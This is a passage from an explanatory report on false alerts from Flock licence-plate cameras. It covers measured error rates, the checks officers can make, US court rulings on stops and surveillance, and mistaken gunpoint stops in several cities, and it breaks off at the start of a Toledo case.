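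Flock's cameras did not produce those alerts either. The confusion is understandable because Los Angeles police search Axon's stored reads through Flock's application, and the department let its Flock agreement lapse at about the time the review came out. Red Banyan correctly noted that the cameras had read these plates accurately, but it described the 498 cases as the whole sample of alerts, which leaves out thousands of others.

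### Oak Park's wrongful stops

Oak Park, a village with eight Flock cameras, is one of the few places where anyone counted stops. Police reported each one to a citizens' oversight committee. *May 2024 Flock Analysis*, by the committee's chair (Barnhart, 2024), covers August 2022 to April 2024. In that period, the cameras scanned more than five million plates and police made 37 stops. Of these, 32 were for vehicles reported stolen, and 15 of the 32 were mistakes caused by out-of-date records in the Illinois police database.

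That is 47 per cent of the stolen-vehicle stops, or 41 per cent of all 37. Barnhart, who wanted the village to cancel its contract, used the higher figure, which is legitimate if readers know that it excludes the five stops for other crimes. A defender of the cameras could use the same data to claim three wrongful stops per million scans, which would also be accurate but would do little to reassure a driver whom officers had just ordered out of a car.

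The errors were largely outside the village's control. Other jurisdictions had reported 24 of the 32 vehicles stolen, and Barnhart noted that Oak Park police could do little to correct the record when another force had recovered a car. The drivers and occupants were Black in 14 of the 15 mistaken stops, and police reported the race as unknown in the other. Black drivers accounted for 76 per cent of all the stops.

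If the 32 stops were a random sample of what such cameras produce, the long-run share of mistakes could plausibly be anywhere from about 31 to 64 per cent, a wide range because the sample is small. Other counts from the village also found a large share of mistakes. In *Zine analyzes Flock ALPR cameras in Oak Park, IL*, campaigners put the share of mistaken stops in the first 10 months at 40 per cent, including some due to officer error. The Institute for Justice found from the committee's reports that a third or more of stops in a typical period ended with police releasing the driver because of data problems.

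Oak Park's records can't be used to calculate a false-alert rate, because police acted on so few alerts. Wednesday Journal (2024), a local newspaper, reported that cameras made about four million scans from July 2023 to June 2024, and that 17 cars triggered alerts, leading police to attempt stops. The 17 must be the attempted stops rather than all the alerts, because police had reported alerts for 140 stolen cars, 15 felony vehicles and 13 missing people in April 2024 alone, according to Barnhart. Police made no stops on Flock alerts in the first four months of that year, which they attributed to a shortage of officers.

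In a later reporting period, police made only two stops, which led to four arrests, according to Wednesday Journal (2025). A percentage based on so few stops would mean very little.

Most alerts in Roseville were false, but no misread led to a stop. In Oak Park, more than a third of stops were mistakes. The mistakes Barnhart counted came from bad records, which can't be detected by comparing two plates.

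### A million alerts in Oakland

Oakland's police have published the largest count of alerts, but no error rate. Their annual report on their 290 Flock cameras is included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026). In 2025 the cameras made 638,747,333 reads and produced 1,099,837 alerts, about one for every 581 reads, or roughly 3,000 a day.

Official hot lists accounted for 657,345 of the alerts. Another 111,587 came from lists that Oakland police made themselves, and 330,905 from other departments' lists. Of the official alerts, 620,331 were for stolen plates and 33,235 were for stolen vehicles. The department's text appears to give 92,326 alerts for felony vehicles in 2025 and 3,779 in 2024, but the official total adds up exactly if 3,779 is the 2025 figure.

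The million alerts include repeats, because a stolen car triggers another one each time it passes a camera, as critics pointed out in Guessing Headlights' *Oakland Police Swamped by Over One Million Camera Alerts*. One critic, Bryan Culbertson, put the number of vehicles actually stolen at around 3,000. If he is right, the 33,235 stolen-vehicle alerts would average about 11 per stolen car, though some of the cars passing through Oakland were presumably stolen elsewhere.

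Stolen plates triggered almost 19 times as many alerts as stolen vehicles did, which is harder to explain. Thieves may have been using the plates for months, owners may have been driving with plates that nobody had cleared from the list, or the software may have been misreading other plates as listed ones. Finding out would require checking a sample of the alerts against the photographs and the original records.

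Oakland police didn't have the staff to respond to these alerts or audit them. They kept notifications for stolen plates and stolen vehicles switched off, and were waiting for Flock to build a feature that would turn them on only when officers were less busy. So the most numerous alerts could not have led officers directly to a stop. It would be misleading to count the million alerts as all successes or all errors.

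Routine delays can also leave records out of date. According to the department's policy, its system downloads the general hot lists at least once a day, but the agencies that maintain the lists may change them more often. If police recover a stolen car in the morning and promptly clear the entry, a camera using the previous download can still flag the owner on the drive home.

### What Flock's accuracy figures measure

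Flock has given accuracy figures ranging from 93 to 99 per cent, according to Jalopnik. The 93 per cent figure, which Red Banyan traced to litigation, is the share of plates that Flock's cameras capture accurately. According to Red Banyan, Flock also publishes figures for the best conditions, in which it says its cameras detect more than 98 per cent of plates, read more than 96 per cent of characters correctly and identify the state correctly more than 97 per cent of the time.

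These figures can't all measure the same thing. If the software reads each character correctly 99 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will read all of a seven-character plate correctly about 93 per cent of the time (0.99 to the seventh power). The top of Flock's range could therefore be the accuracy per character, and the bottom the accuracy per plate, of the same software. Flock has not published how it arrived at its numbers, so this is only a possibility.

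By the same arithmetic, if the 96 per cent figure is accuracy per character, as Red Banyan takes it to be, only about 75 per cent of seven-character plates would be read completely correctly. In practice, the share would be higher because errors tend to cluster on the same plates. A muddy plate may have four characters misread, while a clean one has none. How much higher depends on the plates.

The Institute for Justice inferred from the 93 per cent figure that well over a billion readings are inaccurate every month. Flock reports 20 billion reads a month, and seven per cent of that is 1.4 billion.

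Not every failure to capture a plate accurately can cause a false alert. A camera can get a character wrong, but it can also miss the plate or produce text so uncertain that Flock Safety withholds it from users. In the last two cases, a stolen car can go by undetected, but police receive no alert. These failures may not be among the 20 billion, if Flock counts only the plates it manages to read.

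Flock Safety's own customer guide to testing plate readers treats capture rate and accuracy as separate measures. Without both figures, nobody can work out how many of the seven failures in 100 are misreads. Even if all 1.4 billion were misreads, most would match no listed plate. The Institute's better-supported point is that the great majority of scanned plates have nothing to do with any investigation, which is why the base rate is so low.

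An independent test could settle much of this. The research firm IPVM has tested and ranked plate readers from Motorola, Axis, Genetec, Rekor and several other companies. IPVM says that over two years it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's products and that Flock blocked the purchases. A Flock spokesperson told a Texas newspaper that IPVM tested cameras in an indoor laboratory, but Flock later retracted the claim.

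In *Clocking Flock*, an article in the trade magazine Security Management, security consultant Jon Polly gave a technical reason for doubting Flock's figures. He said specialised plate readers can work at up to 200 miles per hour, while Flock uses something closer to ordinary surveillance cameras, which depend heavily on light and weather and do worse with fast traffic. If so, a single national accuracy figure would hide large differences between a camera at the entrance to a housing estate and one beside a motorway.

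Flock also says that for every million vehicle alerts it sends, police flag only nine as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify this figure. According to Slashdot, Flock's chief executive has separately claimed that officers question fewer than one alert in a million.

Neither figure is believable as a false-alert rate. Roseville's police found 1,011 misreads among 1,427 alerts. At nine per million, it would take about 112 million alerts to produce that many. The most likely explanation is that officers rarely report bad alerts to Flock, even when they notice them. An officer who sees that the plate is wrong has good reason to move on to the next call, and more than 650,000 of Oakland's 2025 alerts never reached officers at all.

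## What police must check before acting on an alert

An officer who receives an alert can make five checks before stopping the car. In order, they are:

1. Read the plate in the alert's photograph, and on the car if it is in view, and compare every character with the text of the alert.
2. Confirm the issuing state and the type of plate.
3. Compare the car's make, model and colour with those in the record.
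4. Search the live stolen-vehicle database for the plate.
5. Ask the agency that made the entry whether police still want the car.

An officer who can see the car can read the plate and check which state issued it in seconds. The officer can look up the record on the patrol car's computer or ask a dispatcher to do it. Calling the agency that entered the record is quick only if someone there answers promptly.

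A database search helps only if the officer types in the plate number on the car. The officer in Plymouth typed in the text of the alert instead.

Searching the database again will show whether another agency has cleared an entry since the camera system last downloaded its hot list. It won't expose a record that should have been cleared but wasn't, because that record is still in the database. An officer who looked up Brian Hofer's rental car in 2018 would presumably have seen it listed as stolen.

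Usually only the agency that made the entry can confirm that it is valid. The FBI calls this step hit confirmation, and its rules for NCIC give the agency 10 minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour for a routine one. Ten minutes is a long time to follow a moving car, so an officer may well stop the driver first and confirm afterwards.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
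| Compare the plate with the alert text | Misread characters; extra characters in a partial match | The same number on another state's plate; stale records |
| Confirm the state and plate type | The same number on another state's plate or on a temporary plate | Stale records; plates that somebody listed by mistake |
| Compare make, model and colour | Many misreads; wrong-state matches, such as the Montana motorcycle in Aurora | Stale records, because the record describes the right car |
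| Search the live record for the number on the car | Misreads; entries cleared since the last download | Stale records that nobody has cleared |
| Ask the agency that made the entry | Stale records; mistaken entries, if the agency rereads the original report | Recoveries that nobody reported to the agency |

If a car's make or colour doesn't match the alert, the camera may have misread the plate, or a thief may have moved a stolen plate to another car. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General describes switching plates as a way to evade capture. An officer can usually tell which happened by reading the plate again.

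The record of a lost or stolen plate may not describe a vehicle, so officers sometimes cannot check whether the car matches. Lost or stolen plates triggered most of Oakland's official alerts.

### How much the policies require

San Francisco taught its officers that an alert did not automatically justify a stop. It told them to confirm the plate by eye and then confirm with the system that the number was wanted, as Judge William Sessions explained in *Green v. City & Cnty. of San Francisco* (2014), the leading court decision on mistaken plate-reader stops. The International Association of Chiefs of Police recommended the same two steps in a model policy in August 2010. The policy required the visual check but asked officers to check the plate's current status only "when circumstances allow".

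Los Angeles requires officers to "attempt to verify" a record, so an officer who tries to look up a plate and gets no answer has still followed the rule. The wording also makes violations hard to prove, because a quick glance at the screen could count as an attempt.

Neither San Francisco's two steps nor those in the model policy include a call to the agency that made the entry, so an officer could follow either set and still stop the owner of a recovered car.

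San Francisco's rule also failed to specify which officer should make the checks when one police car received the alert and another made the stop. The ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco*, a short account of the case, criticised the city for adopting plate readers without a formal policy requiring the camera's operator to verify reads.

### Why officers skip the checks

Alerts often arrive when they are hard to check. The officer may be driving, perhaps at night and in traffic, with the wanted car moving away. To look up a record, the officer has to look at a computer instead of the road. In Los Angeles, the officer has to do this even to learn why the plate is listed.

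An officer who can't verify an alert can let the car go, but if the car was stolen, the police may not find it again.

When more than one officer is involved, each may assume that another has made the checks. This is a particular risk with fixed cameras, because the officer who first sees the photograph may be miles from the one who finds the car.

People also tend to accept a computer's output, which psychologists call automation bias. Two experiments on matching tasks suggest how this bias might affect an officer comparing plates.

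In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012) studied 23 fingerprint examiners during their normal casework. Examiners use a computer to search a database for prints that resemble one from a crime scene, and it lists the candidates with the most similar first. The researchers gave the examiners 3,680 of these lists, a total of 55,200 comparisons, and varied the position of the true match. The examiners were more likely to identify the wrong print when it was near the top of the list, even if the right one was further down. These trained experts gave some weight to the computer's ranking when they should have been judging only the prints.

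In the other experiment, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label with an earlier decision that the faces belonged to the same person or to different people. Some of these volunteers believed a computer had made the decision, and others believed a human had. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, and the supposed source made no difference.

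The volunteers with labels were as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones as those without. They had looked at the faces properly, but a label reading "same" made them more likely to call a pair a match. If officers behave similarly, telling them to look harder may not help much. Having them read the plate aloud to a dispatcher before they see the text of the alert might work better.

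The bias is probably weaker for plates than for faces or fingerprints, because plates are much easier to compare: each character is either the same or different. But it may still matter. Police in Plymouth had a close-up of Joel Feder's plate and still missed two digits.

### Does an unchecked alert justify a stop?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court held in *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979) that stopping a car is a seizure. To make a brief investigative stop, an officer needs reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts that point to a crime. This is more than a hunch but less than probable cause, the standard for an arrest. The legal question is whether an unchecked alert provides reasonable suspicion.

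There is a respectable argument that an alert alone gives an officer reasonable suspicion. An alert is specific, since it links a particular plate to a particular police record, and reasonable suspicion doesn't require the officer to be more likely right than wrong. Even in Roseville, where most of the reviewed alerts were misreads, 29 per cent matched a listed plate, and a chance of that size might be enough if probability were all that mattered.

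The argument is weaker when the officer could easily have found out more. Reading the seven characters on the plate of the car ahead takes two seconds and would catch most misreads, so it is hard to call a suspicion reasonable if the officer had the chance to check and didn't. This was the main issue in Denise Green's case.

### The stop of Denise Green

Green, a 47-year-old Black woman with no criminal record, was driving her burgundy 1992 Lexus along Mission Street in San Francisco at about 11:15 p.m. on March 30, 2009. A plate reader on a passing police car misread her plate, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which was on the hot list.

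The photograph was too dark and blurry to read, and Officer Alberto Esparza, in the camera car, couldn't see the plate itself. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the alert to other officers. He described a dark Lexus, read out the wrong number, 5SOW750, and asked the dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher confirmed that police wanted that plate and that it belonged to a grey GMC truck.

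Esparza did not say whether he had confirmed the plate by eye. Sergeant Ja Han Kim, who was nearby and heard the radio traffic, saw Green's car go past. He noticed that the first three characters of its plate matched, but did not read the rest. He asked Esparza to describe the car again, and Esparza said it was a dark burgundy Lexus.

Kim followed Green while he waited for other officers. He was directly behind her at a red light and had a clear view of her plate. He later admitted that if he had read the full plate, he would have had no reasonable suspicion to stop her.

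Green pulled over at once when Kim signalled. At least four officers, and as many as six by her estimate, pointed guns, including a shotgun, at her. Kim ordered her to her knees and handcuffed her. She had knee problems, and he had to help her up.

The officers searched Green and her car and found nothing. Kim checked the full number on her plate only after the search, and the check showed that the Lexus was hers and that nobody had ever reported it stolen. Green said that she spent at least 10 minutes in handcuffs and that the whole stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The city maintained that it was much shorter.

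### What the appeals court decided

Green sued the city, its police department and Kim. A federal trial judge ruled against her without a trial. He thought Kim could reasonably assume that Esparza had checked the plate, since Esparza hadn't said otherwise, and he called the error a good-faith mistake.

On May 12, 2014, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, reversed that decision. Sessions, writing for the three judges, accepted that the trial judge's view of Kim's assumption was plausible. But a judge who decides a case without a trial must resolve any factual doubt in the losing side's favor, and a jury could reasonably see the assumption differently.

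An officer may generally rely on what a colleague tells him. If Esparza had misread the plate himself and reported a match, Kim could lawfully have acted on that report. But Esparza did not say he had checked the plate, and no policy made him solely responsible for checking it. Kim also knew that the listed plate belonged to a grey truck, and he had several chances to read the plate in front of him.

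The city argued that the mismatch between the Lexus and the truck might have meant the plates were stolen. The court replied that the mismatch arguably called for further investigation, especially since the system often made such mistakes.

The judges also found that a jury could decide the stop had become an arrest, which would require probable cause. The Ninth Circuit allows officers to use highly intrusive tactics in an investigative stop only in special circumstances, such as when a suspect resists, when officers have information that the suspect is armed, or when a violent crime has just happened or is about to happen. None of these applied to Green, and the suspicion that the car was stolen did not by itself show that its driver was dangerous.

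The same facts supported her claim of excessive force. By her account, several officers kept their guns pointed at her after Kim had handcuffed her. They had been trained to point their weapons at the ground when the threat was low. Kim argued that he was not responsible because he had holstered his own gun, but the court answered that he had done so only because he was the one handcuffing her.

The court also refused Green's request to rule in her favour on some claims without a trial. The city then settled for about $500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), so no jury decided whether Kim had acted reasonably. The newspaper traced San Francisco's facial recognition ban to a review of city policy that began with Green's case.

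The judges decided that a jury should consider whether Kim could rely on a check that nobody had told him about. They did not have to decide whether an unconfirmed alert was enough to justify a stop, because San Francisco had not disputed that it was insufficient. After the ruling, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) announced that the court had put police "on notice" that an alert without human verification was not enough to pull someone over. That was sound advice to police, but it went somewhat further than the decision.

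### When the record is wrong

In Green's case, the camera misread her plate. If her plate had really been on the list because of an old theft, Kim could have read every character, confirmed the entry with the dispatcher and still stopped an innocent woman. He would probably have had reasonable suspicion for the stop, whether or not the court thought the guns were justified.

Two Supreme Court decisions make that likely, although neither involved a plate reader. In *Kansas v. Glover* (2020), a sheriff's deputy looked up the plate of a pickup truck and found that Kansas had revoked the registered owner's driving licence. He assumed the owner was driving and stopped the truck. The court held, by eight votes to one, that this was a reasonable inference because the deputy knew nothing that contradicted it.

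In *Traft v. Commonwealth* (2018), Kentucky's Supreme Court upheld a stop based on a plate reader alert for a car whose owner had an outstanding warrant. An officer who has confirmed that a car is listed as stolen has at least as good a reason to stop it.

*Glover* also gives drivers an argument, because the majority explained that other facts can remove the suspicion, for example if the officer knows that the owner is in his sixties but sees that the driver is in her twenties. If the alert is for a grey truck and the officer sees a burgundy Lexus, that is surely a fact of the same kind.

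Justice Elena Kagan, who agreed with the result, suggested that a defendant could challenge such a stop with evidence about how often similar stops turn out to be justified. Figures like those from Roseville and Oak Park would help, but so few police departments publish them that most drivers will struggle to find any.

The other decision, *Herring v. United States* (2009), involved an outdated warrant record. When Bennie Dean Herring visited an impound lot in Alabama, an investigator asked a neighbouring county whether he was wanted. A clerk there found an arrest warrant in the county's database. Police arrested him and found methamphetamine and a pistol. Within about 15 minutes, the clerk discovered that the county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier and that nobody had updated the database.

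The Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unconstitutional but, by five votes to four, allowed prosecutors to use the evidence. Courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct. In the majority's view, excluding this evidence over an isolated, careless record-keeping error would deter very little and might free a guilty man.

The best argument for an officer who stops a car because of a stale record is that he has checked what he could, and penalising him won't make a clerk in another county clear entries any faster. But if courts excuse the officer for trusting the record and rarely hold the clerk responsible, nobody has much legal reason to keep the database accurate. The four dissenting justices thought excluding evidence would give police an incentive to maintain their records properly.

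The majority left open a different result where errors are recurring or systemic, or where police maintain their records recklessly. A court could plausibly call the out-of-date records behind Oak Park's mistaken stops systemic, and might ask why the village's officers kept trusting the database. But the village made few stops, and *Herring* does not specify how many errors would be enough.

None of this directly helps an innocent driver. Police found nothing in Green's car, so there was no evidence to exclude, and a driver in her position has to sue.

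### Suing the police

Officers facing such a lawsuit can claim qualified immunity, which protects them from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The protection is meant to allow for reasonable mistakes.

Kim's claim to immunity failed at that stage of the case. Sessions wrote that the law in 2009 already clearly barred police from using highly intrusive tactics on a cooperative suspect without some particular reason to expect danger. Whether Kim could have reasonably believed he was acting lawfully depended on facts still in dispute, including whether he had reason to think that Esparza hadn't checked the plate.

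An officer who makes both of San Francisco's checks and is misled by a stale record has a much stronger defence than Kim had. He may not have violated the Constitution, and if he did, he can argue that no reasonable officer would have known. An officer who ignores a readable plate has a weaker defence, at least in the nine states where the Ninth Circuit's decisions are binding. Minnesota and Colorado are outside the circuit, so an officer there could argue that no binding decision had settled the question.

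Cities can't claim qualified immunity, but to win against one in federal court, a driver must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. This is difficult if the officer ignored a good written policy. San Francisco's failure to assign responsibility for the visual check therefore mattered to Green's claims against both the city and Kim.

### The lawsuits over Norfolk's and San Jose's cameras

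The most prominent plate-reader rulings of 2026 concern whether police carry out a search in the constitutional sense, and so may need a warrant, when they collect and look through everyone's plate reads. That question is separate from what police must check before acting on an alert, and it arises even if every alert is correct and officers never stop anybody.

In Norfolk, Virginia, residents Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington sued over the city's network of more than 170 Flock cameras. According to WHRO (2026), a local public broadcaster, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car 475 times in four and a half months, or between three and four times a day, and Arrington's 325 times. The plaintiffs argued that police could use such records to piece together a person's daily life.

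The plaintiffs succeeded at first. In early 2025, a federal judge let their case proceed and found that a reasonable person could believe the system violated society's expectations of privacy, according to the Institute for Justice's *New Nationwide Campaign Seeks to Stop Warrantless Use of License Plate Reader* (2025).

Norfolk won the lawsuit over its cameras in January 2026. The Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* explains that the court found the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements. The judge wrote that it was hard to say definitively when a network would capture that much, but that for Norfolk, at least, the answer was "not today". This suggests that a court might rule differently on a larger network.

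The plaintiffs' lawyers announced an appeal the same day, in the Institute for Justice's *Hampton Roads Residents Will Appeal Court Decision Upholding Norfolk’s License Plate Reader* (2026). The Policing Project supports them in a brief arguing that the court should consider the other surveillance systems connected to the cameras as well as the cameras themselves. In a brief filed in April and described in the ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk*, the ACLU and EFF emphasise how much of the data concerns people not suspected of a crime.

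The San Jose lawsuit instead used California's constitution to challenge warrantless police searches of stored plate reads. Two non-profits, SIREN and CAIR California, brought the case. The city's cameras collect millions of records a month, according to EFF's *SIREN and CAIR-CA v. San Jose* (2025). On October 2, 2026, Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the case. He followed an earlier California appeal ruling that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, as Menconi reported in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case* (2026). A separate federal lawsuit against the city was still in progress.

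EFF, which helped represent the two organisations, said it would appeal. Nishar and Crocker (2026), in *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, argued that the judge had ignored Supreme Court decisions on how much location data reveals when police collect it over time.

A federal judge in Oklahoma had relied on two of those decisions the day before. In *United States v. Kyle*, a Tulsa County deputy searched Flock's database for a car because it had California plates. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, although he had seen no violation, according to Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026). The search returned a month of location data, with more than 50 sightings in several states.

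Judge Sara Hill ruled that this was a search and that the deputy had violated the Fourth Amendment. She drew on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), about location records from mobile phone masts, and *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), about Google's location history. In November, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, rejected her reasoning in another case. He held that plate readers provide only snapshots of a car on a public road and that courts should not speculate about what Flock's system might become (Sanders, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*, 2026).

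The Oklahoma defendant won and Schmidt lost, even though the defendant's car appeared in the data less often, about twice a day, than Schmidt's did in Norfolk. The number of photographs therefore doesn't explain the different results. The judges disagree about whether a series of separate sightings is comparable to the record a phone leaves. It may also have mattered that the Oklahoma deputy had looked up one driver's movements without good reason, while the Norfolk plaintiffs were challenging the whole programme.

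Commentators disagree about where the law is heading. Reason described the legal challenges as almost uniformly unsuccessful. A month later, and before the Alabama decision, the law scholar Matthew Tokson argued in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (2026) that recent federal and state cases indicate the cameras are unconstitutional. Judging by the number of rulings, Reason's description was more accurate, but a single decision from a federal appeals court could carry more weight than many from trial judges.

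A victory for the plaintiffs would not necessarily stop false alerts. Hill's ruling concerned a month of stored sightings, which alerts do not use. A court could require a warrant to search a driver's past movements but still let police check each passing plate against a list of stolen cars, and that list could include cars already returned to their owners.

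## Why a wrong alert can end at gunpoint

Many police officers are trained to treat a suspected stolen car as dangerous. When they get an alert for one, they may make a high-risk stop, also called a felony stop, in which they call for backup, draw their weapons and order everyone out of the car. If the alert is wrong, several officers can end up pointing guns at an innocent driver before anyone asks to see a licence.

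### How a high-risk stop works

In an ordinary traffic stop, an officer walks up to the window and asks for the driver's licence and registration. The driver can explain, and the papers may clear up a mistake within minutes.

In a high-risk stop, officers keep their distance. In Los Angeles, they typically ask for more police cars, a supervisor and air support, according to the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General. They draw their weapons, use their own vehicle as a barrier and call out commands. The driver and any passengers get out, and officers take them into custody. In Aurora, Colorado, officers also told people to lie face down on the ground, a police spokesperson told the Denver television station 9NEWS in 2020.

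This protects officers because no officer has to stand beside the window of a car whose driver may have a gun. But officers hear the driver's explanation and check the driver's papers only after handcuffing everyone in the car. Until then, their best chance of finding a mistake is to read the rear plate and radio it to a dispatcher.

Departments differ in how they decide when to use these tactics. Los Angeles officers must broadcast a special code if a plate is connected with people or vehicles considered armed and dangerous, and that generally leads to a high-risk stop. Otherwise, they decide based on what they find when they look up the plate. Aurora trained its officers to make high-risk stops of stolen cars, but the spokesperson said it had no written policy on when or how to do so.

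A wrong alert can also lead to a milder stop. In Leitchfield, Kentucky, a Flock camera misread a plate and an officer ordered the driver out of the car. A second officer checked the plate with a dispatcher and found that it was not listed as stolen, and police let the driver go. Officers apparently never drew a gun, according to the police statement in K105's *Leitchfield PD releases bodycam footage & statement*.

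### The safety argument

An officer who stops a stolen car has good reason to suspect a crime and usually doesn't know who is inside. The driver may be a teenager on a joyride or someone who stole the car to commit a robbery, and either may try to escape. Officers draw guns and call for backup to persuade the driver that running or fighting is hopeless.

Some drivers do flee from police. In May 2025, deputies in Douglas County, Colorado, found a stolen vehicle after a Flock alert. The driver fled and crashed into a building, but nobody was hurt, according to the sheriff's office's *Another Night, Another DCSO Flock Success Story*. In Los Angeles, alerts led to nine pursuits in two months. One suspect drove so erratically that the underside of the car hit the road, and in another case officers used physical force to get a suspect to the ground.

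Of the 74 people Los Angeles police arrested after alerts, 49 faced charges of stealing or taking a vehicle. Three, or about 4 per cent, faced charges of having a gun despite a felony conviction. The share who had guns was probably higher, because that charge applies only to people legally barred from owning one. A few others faced charges such as robbery or assault with a deadly weapon. None of the nine pursuits ended in gunfire, though a defender of high-risk stops could reasonably credit the tactics for that.

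But the argument depends on the car being stolen. Drawing a gun on an innocent driver creates a new danger, because a frightened person may reach for a phone or misunderstand a shouted order. Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, warned that such a mistake could turn deadly. The Institute's list of incidents includes no deaths so far.

Police usually defend mistaken stops by pointing to what the officers knew. In Lehi, Utah, officers made a high-risk stop of a car with a child inside, wrongly believing the car was stolen. The police chief said the level of force was right given the information they had, but promised further training, according to Gephardt Daily's *Lehi police chief issues statement after officers draw guns*. That defence is fair if the officers had no way of learning more, but much weaker if they could have read the plate.

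### How often officers draw their guns

Officers used high-risk tactics in 46 (68 per cent) of the 68 Los Angeles stops that ended in arrest. Officers pointed guns at innocent people in nearly two-thirds of the Institute for Justice's cases of mistaken stops.

The two figures are similar but describe different groups of stops. The Los Angeles figure covers stops in which police found someone to arrest, so it doesn't measure how often officers drew guns after a false alert. The Institute's figure covers mistaken stops, but drivers held at gunpoint are more likely to call a reporter or a lawyer than drivers who got an apology, so the true share for all mistaken stops is probably lower.

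The Institute has added incidents to its list since making that estimate. Leaving out Roseville, its short descriptions mention drawn guns in 17 of 36 incidents, including all nine that were clearly misreads. But officers do not always draw guns after a misread. The Leitchfield stop, which is not on the list, was also a misread.

### Why an alert leaves so little time for doubt

An officer who gets a live alert may have only a few minutes to check whether the car is the right one before it is gone, while a detective who finds a car in stored images can take an afternoon.

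An alert can also bring several police cars to one place, as in Plymouth, where four boxed in Joel Feder's Range Rover. Each arriving car may scan the plate and set off another alert, as often happened in Los Angeles. A second alert may not confirm the first, since both cameras have compared the plate with the same hot-list entry, but an officer may take it as confirmation.

Officers who arrive as backup see a colleague with a gun drawn and reasonably assume it is justified. The armed stop then continues unless someone speaks up, and the person who made the mistake is best placed to do so.

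Flock says its alerts are only investigative leads, according to Focal News' *Flock Camera Alerts Lead to Armed Stops of Innocent Drivers, Records Show* (2026). But a lead about a moving car loses most of its value within minutes.

But lack of time can't explain every missed check. Officers often wait for backup before a high-risk stop, and they can call a dispatcher while they wait. The sergeant who stopped Denise Green in San Francisco had sat right behind her at a red light.

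### A motorcycle's number in Aurora

On August 2, 2020, Brittney Gilliam was driving her six-year-old daughter, her 12-year-old sister and two nieces, aged 14 and 17, to a nail salon in Aurora. A plate reader at an intersection flagged her blue SUV because a stolen motorcycle in Montana had the same plate number.

Vanessa Wilson, then Aurora's police chief, told 9NEWS that the city's plate readers recognised only the number and could not distinguish a Montana plate from a Colorado one, or a motorcycle's plate from a car's. If she was right, the camera read Gilliam's number correctly but missed the state and vehicle type, which would have shown that the two vehicles were different.

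The officers didn't check whether the SUV fitted the description of the stolen vehicle, according to Wyoming Public Media's *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint*. Gilliam's own car had been reported missing earlier that year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). This may have made the alert seem more believable, though it is unclear whether the officers knew about it when they drew their guns.

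The officers made all five lie face down in a car park. They handcuffed Gilliam and the girls aged 12 and 17, and kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes, according to PBS. Body camera video shows an officer comforting one of the handcuffed girls and telling her, "It's for our safety."

Wilson apologised and said her officers should have checked whether the car was stolen. She said they had followed the department's high-risk procedure, but that officers needed discretion to depart from it. Gilliam thought an officer could simply have taken her aside and asked a few questions. Prosecutors called the stop "unacceptable and preventable" but did not charge the officers. The city settled with the family for $1.9 million in 2024.

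Wilson's two statements are in tension. If the officers followed procedure, it allowed them to order a six-year-old to the ground at gunpoint over a motorcycle.

### One wrong character in Española and Sherwood

Police in Española, New Mexico, held innocent young people at gunpoint twice in the summer of 2023. In the first stop, officers detained two sisters and handcuffed the younger one, who was 12, after a camera misread the last digit of their car's license plate as a 7 instead of a 2. Checking that digit on the car would have shown the mistake. The stop led to a lawsuit against the city.

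The second stop came about a month later, according to CBS News, although the Institute for Justice dates both to July. Officers held a 17-year-old honours student at gunpoint on his way home from school because they mistook his car for one linked to a string of armed robberies. They had a stronger reason to draw their guns than the officers in the sisters' case, since the man they wanted was probably armed. It is harder to tell which check was missed, because published accounts of the cause differ. Neither CBS News nor the Institute reports a settlement in either case.

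On February 11, 2026, Officer Seth Kinkade in Sherwood, Arkansas, received an alert for a stolen plate, APX 55Y, on a black Chevrolet Tahoe. He wrote in his report that he had confirmed the number from the plate reader's photograph, according to Carscoops' *Arkansas Police Drew Guns On A Family*. The Tahoe's plate was actually APX 55X.

Kinkade ordered the driver out at gunpoint and handcuffed him. A second officer, Joe Lackey, did the same to the driver's partner, whose six-week-old baby was in the back. As the officers walked to the rear of the car, a dispatcher radioed that the plate had no record in NCIC. Kinkade asked, "Are you sure?" Carscoops' *Cops Draw Guns On Arkansas Family After ALPR Camera Flags Wrong Plate* reports the exchange.

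The officers then let the couple go. Kinkade told them the camera had flagged their car. In his report, he also blamed a broken plate frame and said he had advised the woman to remove it. He may have been partly right, since a frame that covers one lower arm of an X could make it look like a Y. In that case, the software and the officer could have made the same mistake from the same photograph. But the frame does not explain why police drew their guns before hearing back from the dispatcher, who answered moments after the handcuffs went on.

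### The police dog in Toledo

On April 11, 2024, police in Toledo, Ohio, stopped Brandon Upchurch in his red Dodge Ram pickup. A Flock camera had misread a 7 on his plate as a 2, producing the plate number of a stolen Chevrolet Malibu. The stop caused more harm than any other described here, although an officer had the correct plate number before the worst of the harm occurred.

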